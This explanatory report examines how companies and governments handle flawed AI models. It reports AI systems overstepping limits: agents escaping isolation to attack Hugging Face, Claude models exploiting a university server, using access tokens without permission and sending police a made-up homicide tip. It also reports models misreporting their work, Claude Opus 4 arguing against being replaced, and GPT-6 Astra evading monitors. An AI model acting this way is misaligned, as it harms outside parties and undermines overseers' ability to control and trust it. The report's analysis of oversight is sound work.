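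It is unclear how much testing the Pentagon did. Some experimental contracts may not require tests or risk assessments, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. But Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the institute, said the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies badly needed such checks because the department meant to use the models for critical national security problems. The department had also cut the office that oversees its weapons testing. The clearance that Grok received for GenAI.mil covers the secure handling of sensitive unclassified data but does not certify that the model's answers are correct or that outsiders can't manipulate them.

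GSA had a more relevant process. In August 2025, its AI chief said staff would run Grok 3 and Grok 4 through sets of test questions and take the results to a safety board. Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal* says this review found Grok 4 suitable. Yet GSA officials later warned that Grok was easy to manipulate. Both accounts can be true if the tests didn't measure how easily Grok could be manipulated, or if a later review was stricter.

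Reviewers found serious flaws in Grok, and the Pentagon still put it on classified networks. Some of the harm would fall on the Pentagon, since leaked plans or corrupted intelligence could make it lose a battle. Much of the harm from a wrong target would fall on civilians. A better test would have changed the outcome only if a bad result had blocked the purchase, or if someone independent of the officials who wanted Grok had been able to refuse it. GSA's staff came closest to having that power, but the White House overrode them within weeks.

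## OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and the use of flawed models inside the company

Although the Pentagon took on Grok despite warnings, OpenAI cancelled a language model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of bad test results. It made the decision in late September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two areas. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. It had also improved in one way, as it gave up less easily.

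Both faults matter more in an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, than in a chatbot that only answers questions. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program may never look at the steps it took. If the agent skips the final test and reports that the program passed, the customer may have a broken program and no reason to check it.

OpenAI did not publish the test scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell slightly short of a strict standard or behaved so badly that any company would have held it back.

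### Persistence and permission

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement that developers have to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Kobie, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, 2026). A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that has learned to keep going may also try to get around restrictions.

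Suppose an agent finds that a folder it needs is locked, and it knows a way around the lock. Let a be the chance that the user would approve, b the benefit of finishing the task, c the harm of going ahead when the user would have refused, and k the cost of interrupting the user to ask. Stopping is worth 0. The other two choices are worth

go ahead: a × b − (1 − a) × c

ask first: a × b − k

Asking is better than going ahead when (1 − a) × c is greater than k, where a is the probability that the user would approve, c is the harm done by an unapproved action and k is the burden of a question. Suppose an approved action is worth 10, c is 50 and k is 1, all invented values. An agent that is 90 percent sure of approval can expect 4 from going ahead and 8 from asking. At 99 percent, going ahead is worth 9.4 and asking 8.9, so a question would waste the user's time. A lazy model that neither acts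 nor asks gets nothing in either case. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently had the opposite fault and went ahead when it should have asked.

This trade-off explains the dishonesty less well than the failure to ask, because a model can work hard at a task and still report truthfully that it failed. But both faults could come from *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. A grader that checks only whether the work looks finished will reward a model for ignoring a restriction or hiding gaps in its work. OpenAI seems to suspect its own training methods. According to Bao's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra on the Eve of Its Developer Conference*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's report, Jain said OpenAI would examine each stage of development, especially whether its reinforcement learning tasks encouraged the right behavior.

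### What the cancellation left in place

Although OpenAI cancelled Astra, it planned to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on the result, Bao reports. The account is secondhand, but the plan makes economic sense because the base model is the most expensive part.

Suppose a new base model costs 100, and each further round of training costs 10 and has a 20 percent chance of producing a model that passes the safety tests. On average a developer would need five rounds, costing 50. Starting again would add 100 for a new base model. Reuse is therefore cheaper unless the fault comes from the base model itself, in which case further training may never remove it. The 100 saved is a future expense, so counting it is not a sunk-cost mistake.

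Another risk, however, is that repeated attempts make it more likely that a flawed model will pass the tests by chance. If the tests wrongly pass a flawed model 5 percent of the time and a developer trains and tests ten flawed models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The developer would then release a model that passed the tests but still had the flaw. Using new tests for each round would reduce this risk, as would a final set of tests that the training team never sees.

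The cancellation also applied only to the public release. Neither Pearl nor Bao mentions whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Some use would be hard to avoid, since researchers have to give a model work to do to learn why it misreports that work. But running it on practice tasks is very different from letting it write the company's code.

OpenAI probably lost little by dropping the release. It had launched the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 and could keep selling it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on another new OpenAI model one day after the cancellation became public. In the decision rule, V for GPT-6.1 Astra was only what it would have added to these two models.

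Releasing Astra could have been unusually damaging. Kobie lists several incidents involving OpenAI's agents that were public by then, including breaches of an Australian health statistics site and of US government websites, and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. Florida's attorney general had just asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party safeguards. Another dishonest agent would have harmed paying customers, who could leave, and given evidence to people already suing the company. OpenAI would have borne more of the harm than it could have expected a year earlier.

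The people who decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra also had results from tests for honesty and for staying within authorized limits, and they took those results into account. By contrast, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that it soon rolled back. The Astra case is good evidence that a company will drop a flawed product when it has measured the flaw, has something else to sell and expects to pay for the damage. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if one of those conditions were missing.

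### How GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same faults

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. The timing fits the plan to retrain the same base model, but it does not prove that the two models share a base model.

The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, improved on one of the two faults. It took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it did worse on honesty in two tests, where both it and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

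OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its work, then released another model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. The two decisions could be consistent, since failing to mention a missing file is less serious than claiming to have done something that never happened, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse in both respects. Nobody outside the company can check, because OpenAI did not publish the scores needed to compare the models.

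The instructions in Codex are a patch for one product, much like xAI's rewritten system prompt for Grok. A business that builds the model into its own software may have to write similar instructions itself.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that even the unchanged results are bad news. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Mowshowitz already considered GPT-6 Astra poorly aligned, and thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground as its models take on harder work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores will overstate how well it ordinarily behaves, and a developer that relies on them will underestimate p, the chance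 of harm.

### A model that staff lost and got back

Another OpenAI model had acted without permission before GPT-6.1 Astra did. Earlier in 2026, staff had limited access to this model, which could work alone for very long periods. It was valuable and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff access was paused after the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered.

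In one case, the model had instructions to share some results only inside the company, but it worked around restrictions and published them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. Some of its steps looked acceptable on their own, even though the whole sequence did not.

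OpenAI then repaired and restricted the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the employee using the model. OpenAI restored limited access some weeks before it published the account on July 20, under the heading "Redeployment."

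The evidence that restoring access was safe is encouraging but limited. OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It did not give the numbers. The model also behaves somewhat differently each time, so a rerun does not always reproduce the failure the safeguards should catch. By July 20, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since it restored access.

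An employee who receives an alert can decide that it is false and let the work continue. That is sensible when most alerts are false, but the employee also wants the task finished, which gives them more reason to ignore the alert than the nurses who received sepsis alerts had.

The harm also spread outside the company. The unauthorized post described a better way to train small language models. OpenAI took it down quickly, but other people had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries in a public contest used the method. Publishing a useful idea did little damage, but if a model had published customers' data or security details, the leak would have been just as hard to undo.

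### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a more serious failure occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to find the limits of their ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

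METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents were dangerous because they were running inside the company, where OpenAI had removed protections that its public products had. According to Bao, OpenAI told the Journal that most of the publicly known incidents involved internal models it never planned to release.

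OpenAI paused some work after these failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the break-in and to early signs that GPT-6 Astra, still unreleased, might be extremely capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates and conditions of the summer's training pauses.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | When work resumed |
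|---|---|---|
| Staff use of the long-running model | Unwanted actions outside its limits | Some weeks before July 20, with limited access and new monitoring |
| Some training of its most advanced models, including some for Astra | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks, on a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions of Astra | The same break-in | August 28 for the large run, once new safety and security requirements were in place |
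| Training of its most capable model, September | An agent got past network limits and reached a public chatbot | Only when OpenAI had enough confidence in its safeguards |

On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Bao notes that GPT-6.1 Astra and the model whose training stopped in September were separate cases.

These pauses set OpenAI back in its race with rivals, but it decided when to pause, wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. When Cruise's cars were suspended, California's vehicle regulator decided when they could return. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for the whole field, under which developers would have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is modeled on the *safety case* used in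 aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases.

The repair seems to have partly worked. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off. GPT-6 Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in, never did. But OpenAI later revised GPT-6 Astra's safety report to stress that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

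On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI had already seen its long-running internal model work around restrictions and reach the public internet, and had paused staff access because of it. California can argue that this was a warning, and OpenAI can reply that it acted on the warning and that the agents in July were taking a different kind of test. If the state wins, OpenAI and its rivals will have to expect a larger share of the cost when an internal model harms outsiders.

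### Who uses internal models and who can stop them

OpenAI's employees use unreleased models as coding agents, and automated systems run them in tests and research. To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Astra was flagged for more serious misbehavior roughly half as often as Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls the company introduced for staff use of Astra. A model has to pass alignment tests before employees can use it. OpenAI restricts access for an initial period before staff can use the model more widely as a coding agent. Whenever Astra can operate tools, a monitoring system checks its written reasoning and actions, and alerts people who can stop the work if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model and paused any work that did not comply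 with the new rules.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a broader scheme that separates research, internal deployment and public release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safeguards for AI in Development* (2026).

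Those 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has noticed the problem. In the September incident, OpenAI's new monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to find the agent that had reached a public chatbot. If 700 agents were misbehaving at once, as at Hugging Face, they could work for a combined 175 hours in 15 minutes. Detecting the problem sooner would therefore help much more than stopping the agents faster once it is detected.

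Detection may also become harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. In most of these tests OpenAI had instructed the model to hide, so the results don't show how likely it is to hide on its own. Even so, monitoring is the company's main protection against a flawed internal model, and it is weakening as the models improve. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of written reasoning to soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

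### The case for keeping flawed models in use

The best argument for using flawed models internally is that it exposes their flaws before the public encounters them. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's failures, but the company noticed them because it was limiting and monitoring the model's internal use. It built new tests from those failures, which helped it make the model safer in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's public release also benefited, because OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' agents on the system it had first used for its own staff.

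A developer that deleted every flawed model would also lose the chance to study how the flaws arose. Researchers need the dishonest version of a model for comparison to learn whether a change in training removes the dishonesty. This is a reason to keep a flawed model for study, but it does not by itself justify using the model to write software or run experiments.

Staff productivity is a separate reason, and a strong one for a company whose engineers rely on AI for much of their work. A model known to skip steps may still save an expert hours if the expert checks the result. OpenAI's employees are better able than most customers to spot a false report, and they can ask the people who trained the model what to watch for. In that respect the new role does reduce p.

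But productivity also gives the company a reason to accept flaws that it would not accept in a product, and much of the worst possible harm would fall elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that internal use brings a developer 5. Ordinary mishaps, such as lost files, have a 20 percent chance of doing harm of 10, of which the developer bears nine-tenths. An escape has a 1 percent chance of doing harm of 1,000, of which the developer bears one-twentieth. The expected cost to the developer is

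0.2 × 10 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3

The developer gains 2.7 by continuing. Society as a whole can expect harm of 2 + 10 = 12 and ends up 7 worse off. Because the developer bears almost all of the harm from the frequent, small accidents, its managers may believe that they bear the risks of their own decisions, even though they bear very little of the harm from the rare one.

Using flawed models for research also creates a longer-lasting risk. If a dishonest agent helps train or test its successor, its mistakes can carry over into the new model. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first publicly released model with a high capability for improving AI systems. As its models become more useful for this work, a false report from one of them would have greater consequences.

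### Scrutiny from outside

Critics object mainly that almost nobody outside the company can examine how it uses internal models, and less that such models exist. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers usually received a model shortly before its public release. Testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also shows little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use or how staff respond to an alert. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well for the few days that outsiders have access.

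Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo evaluates AI models and offers its own monitoring software, so it would benefit from this arrangement, but its argument about timing does not depend on that interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published through the research organization GovAI, similarly recommends continuous access for evaluators, along with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Under its proposal, evaluators would first examine how internal agents are monitored, what permissions those agents have and how well aligned the models are.

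On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments inside the company by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangement has rules for on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments could reveal what the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra left unclear, such as which flawed models employees still use and for what. But access alone does not give evaluators the power to end that use. GSA's staff knew about Grok's faults, and the White House overruled them.

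A fixed waiting period would depend less on anyone's judgment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each saved version of a powerful new model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The auditor would record a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact contents, so the developer could not substitute another version. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early. Training could continue during the wait, which would limit the disruption to the developer.

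The waiting period would give testers time they might otherwise lose to commercial pressure, and it would have delayed staff use of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra without stopping research on its faults. It would do less to prevent accidents like the one in July, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a safety test, which the proposal allows from the first day. Tests run during the wait can also miss flaws. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's failures, which the company noticed during limited internal use. The proposal would therefore also need secure places to run the tests and limited, closely monitored use after the wait.

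## Anthropic's access limits, forced withdrawal and preserved models

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, also found that its models had interfered with outside websites during tests and internal work. In response, it cut its tests off from the live internet in October 2026 but kept the models. Four months earlier, the US government had forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models, apparently because of their capabilities rather than any misbehavior. Anthropic has also promised to keep the files of models it retires so that it could bring them back.

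### What Claude models did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token (a code a program uses to show it has permission), and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The table lists examples from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

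| Model | Setting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages | Sent police a made-up tip about a homicide |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A scientific analysis that needed a tool on a university's website | Ran commands on the university's server |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A local government's property map | Found access tokens in a settings file and used them to query the server behind the map |
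| Claude Mythos 5 | A researcher's statistics project | Took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |

At the university, the model could not reach the tool it needed, but it found a server script that would return any file. It used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw that let it inject commands, and ran them.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence," meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI's long-running internal model also tended to do this.

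These examples do not show how often Claude behaves this way. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had "identified to date" had minimal impact, but the number of known cases depends on how thoroughly it searched. To estimate p, the chance of harm, outsiders would need to know how many times the models worked on the live web and what share of bad actions Anthropic's search would have caught.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

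On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms. Persistence is a poor explanation for this case because the model had no restriction to work around. A person with the same instructions would have known not to send the police an invented sighting. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but training Claude to stop at restrictions would not fix its lack of judgment.

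Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The police department stressed how serious it is for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from a witness. Both may be right, since the model's purpose matters to engineers trying to fix it, but a detective who followed up the tip would have wasted the same amount of time either way.

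The false tip never reached a detective. After Anthropic told police about it, they found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police site had stopped the tip without help from Anthropic's safeguards. "Minimal" is a fair description of what happened, but it is little guide to how much harm similar tips could do on a site with a weaker filter.

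Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days. It told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic said it had shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. It could have warned the police before then, but that would have shortened the delay by ten days at most, since most of the delay came from failing to notice the tip.

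Anthropic had already been looking for misbehavior in its tests. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described automated monitors that had searched the records of recent tests on unreleased models for cases where a model broke out of an isolated environment. That search would probably have missed the tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and had reached the police site through web access that Anthropic had given it. Anthropic had a record of what the model had done but had not searched it for this kind of mistake.

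### Why Anthropic restricted access and kept the models

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." It also moved some tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed computers with stronger containment. The Associated Press reports that it was also changing its training. None of these measures took Haiku 4.5 out of service. Anthropic regularly retires older models, so if it later withdrew Haiku 4.5, that would not by itself show that the false tip was the cause.

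Anthropic had good reason to start with internet access. In its tests, a model could harm an outside website only if it could reach one and then acted badly. Let c be the share of test runs with live internet access, and m the chance of a harmful action in such a run. The chance of harm per run is then

p = c × m

Turning off access immediately reduces c to zero, whatever m is, while retraining reduces m slowly and by an amount that is hard to measure. Withdrawing Haiku 4.5 from sale would have done less, because the tip came from Anthropic's own test, not a customer. At least two other Claude models had also misbehaved, so replacing Haiku with one of them would not have solved the problem.

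However, the restriction applies only inside Anthropic. Customers also send Claude models onto the web, where c is unchanged and m may be no lower. Anthropic addressed a similar worry in September, after more serious incidents in which Claude took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It argued that Claude was unlikely to do this in ordinary use, where nobody instructs it to carry out a cyberattack. In Anthropic's favor, the models kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they did. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

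The October cases weaken that reassurance because two ordinary tasks, a statistics project and a scientific analysis, led to milder versions of the same behavior without any instruction to attack.

New safeguards could protect customers as well, if they work. Anthropic said it had built tools that blocked every case in the report during its tests. This is weak evidence that the tools work, because they only had to catch actions Anthropic already knew about. If there were ten cases, a tool that missed a quarter of all bad actions would have about a 6 percent chance of blocking all ten. The chance would be higher if engineers had designed the tool with those cases in mind.

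Cutting off internet access also makes the tests less informative. A model that works safely on saved copies of websites may behave differently on the live web. Anthropic will have to restore some access, or test on very realistic copies, to learn whether its repairs worked.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's voluntary disclosure was encouraging but underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification." Transluce does this kind of work and would benefit, but the point is sound because Anthropic chose the examples, judged their severity and will decide when the tests go back online. Anthropic did notify every government agency involved and brief the White House, and it withheld the organizations' names partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also admitted that training alone was not yet enough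 to prevent such behavior.

### The withdrawal the government ordered

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such a letter requires a single company, rather than the whole industry, to get a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them. Letting a foreign student in Ohio use Claude Fable 5 could therefore count as an export.

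The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, probably because it had no quick way to check their nationality. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities."

The government seems to have worried that an enemy could use the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, describe fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced AI. That is a different problem from a model that lies or ignores restrictions. Engineers can try to train dishonesty out of a model without making it less useful, but the skill that helps a foreign spy find a weakness in a network may be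 the same one a security company pays for. The remaining options are to limit who can use the model or what it will help them do.

Commerce first eased the order by letting Anthropic release the models to some trusted partners. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce." Accounts differ on what had changed. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic also agreed to cooperate with the government on an AI protocol, DW reported.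 Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safer the models had become and how much the government had changed its mind.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). If foreign intelligence services were about to exploit the models, waiting for a review could have been dangerous. But because the department acted alone and did not publish its grounds, there was little to check its judgment. Mayer Brown warned that the order created uncertainty for AI and cloud computing companies.

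The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude also gave some reason to suspect a political motive. As evidence against this, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, although it received an order rather than a request.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's American employees kept using the models during those 19 days. The license requirement covered foreign staff, so Americans could legally have continued. If they did, the order restricted the models more than it removed them, and Anthropic still benefited from models its customers could no longer use.

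As with OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, removal was technically easy because Anthropic ran the models itself. It disabled both on the day of the order, and customers could switch to older Claude models or a competitor's. But a 19-day outage is weak evidence about permanent removal, since customers may tolerate a short interruption and Anthropic had good reason to work for the models' return.

Mythos 5 left public service because officials feared what it might help someone do. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had used access tokens without permission, and responded by limiting testing. Export controls let the government decide who receives a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests, and Anthropic was left to set the penalty itself.

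### What Anthropic keeps when it retires a model

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights, the stored numbers that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly. It will also keep the weights of future models that its staff use heavily. Both commitments last at least as long as the company does. Anthropic can therefore withdraw a model from service without deleting it, unless something like a court order requires deletion.

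Anthropic gave four reasons to worry about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones. Some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic's "most speculative" reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

The safety argument for preserving weights rests on tests with fictional scenarios. When Claude Opus 4 learned in such a test that it would be taken offline and replaced, it argued for its continued existence. It strongly preferred ethical methods, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that a model will have less reason to resist retirement if its weights will survive. This would require the model to know about the promise, believe it, and treat stored weights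 as a good enough form of survival. Anthropic's commitments cite no test of whether the promise changes what models do, so the safety benefit is plausible but unproven.

The research argument is stronger because researchers and courts may need the exact version that misbehaved, as in the GPT-4o lawsuits. But keeping a model's weights does not give outsiders access to them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement.

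Anthropic says it can't keep every old model running because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. A simple version of that cost is

C = N × f + g × Q

where N is the number of models, f is the cost of keeping one loaded on expensive chips, Q is the total number of requests and g is the cost of answering each one. If a customer moves from an old model to a new one, Q stays the same, so the old model's extra cost is mainly f. Storing its weights on a disk costs far less.

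Some readers doubted that the cost f was too high to pay. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter asked how OpenAI could offer about a hundred models to developers if it was. OpenAI's example shows that a large company can afford to run many models if it wants to, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about how the cost grows. Another commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time, and others disagreed about whether that would be cheap.

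### Interviews and the return of Claude Opus 3

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

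Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it in use after retiring it on January 5, 2026. All paying users of its chat service could still choose the model, and developers could request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings," so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff would review but not edit.

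The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticizes the company for treating its models like people. A language model trained on human writing can produce a moving farewell whether or not it has feelings, and its answers depend heavily on how the interviewer asks. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism, saying that context can bias the answers and that it remains uncertain about models' moral status. It defends the interviews on the grounds that they require few resources and would matter a great deal if models turned out to have interests. That is a reasonable argument for storing weights and recording answers, but it becomes weaker if a model's stated wishes start to influence whether a flawed system stays in service, because that could harm users.

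Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it was released in 2024, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic had withdrawn it for misconduct. But Anthropic chose to bring it back partly because many users loved it. GPT-4o would have met that standard too, so popularity is a poor guide to which models are safe to bring back.

### Study or return to use?

Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, asks why preserving weights is important, and for a flawed model the answer depends on what the owner later does with them. Suppose future study of the model is worth B to society, storing it securely costs k, and there is a probability r that someone will put it back into use, causing net harm h. Society should keep the weights if

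B > k + r × h

With invented values of B = 5, k = 0.1 and h = 50, the right side is 2.6 at r = 0.05, so preservation is worthwhile. At r = 0.1 it is 5.1, so deletion would be slightly better. For most models h is probably small, because a later model can do the same work and few people would choose the old one. But h could be large for a model that is very good at cyberattacks, and for such a model r should include the chance of theft.

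The owner can lower r without deleting anything, for instance by keeping the weights offline, requiring several people to approve their use, and limiting that use to research. Anthropic's 2025 commitments preserve "the ability to make past models available again" and don't require a model to pass any test before it returns. That makes sense for a model retired only because a better one replaced it. If a model was withdrawn over a serious flaw, Anthropic could record the flaw with the weights and require evidence of a repair before anyone used the model outside a study.

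## Laws and contracts that can force removal

Anthropic decides whether its retired models may return to use. Some laws and agreements can override an owner's decision, but each covers only certain flaws and uses. California stopped Cruise's robotaxis by suspending their permits, but a developer needs no permit to run a language model on its own computers. The export-control order of June 2026 ended customers' access to two Claude models, but not necessarily access by Anthropic's own staff.

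### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, took action against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. Everalbum had told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. But according to FTC (2021), the feature was on by default for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

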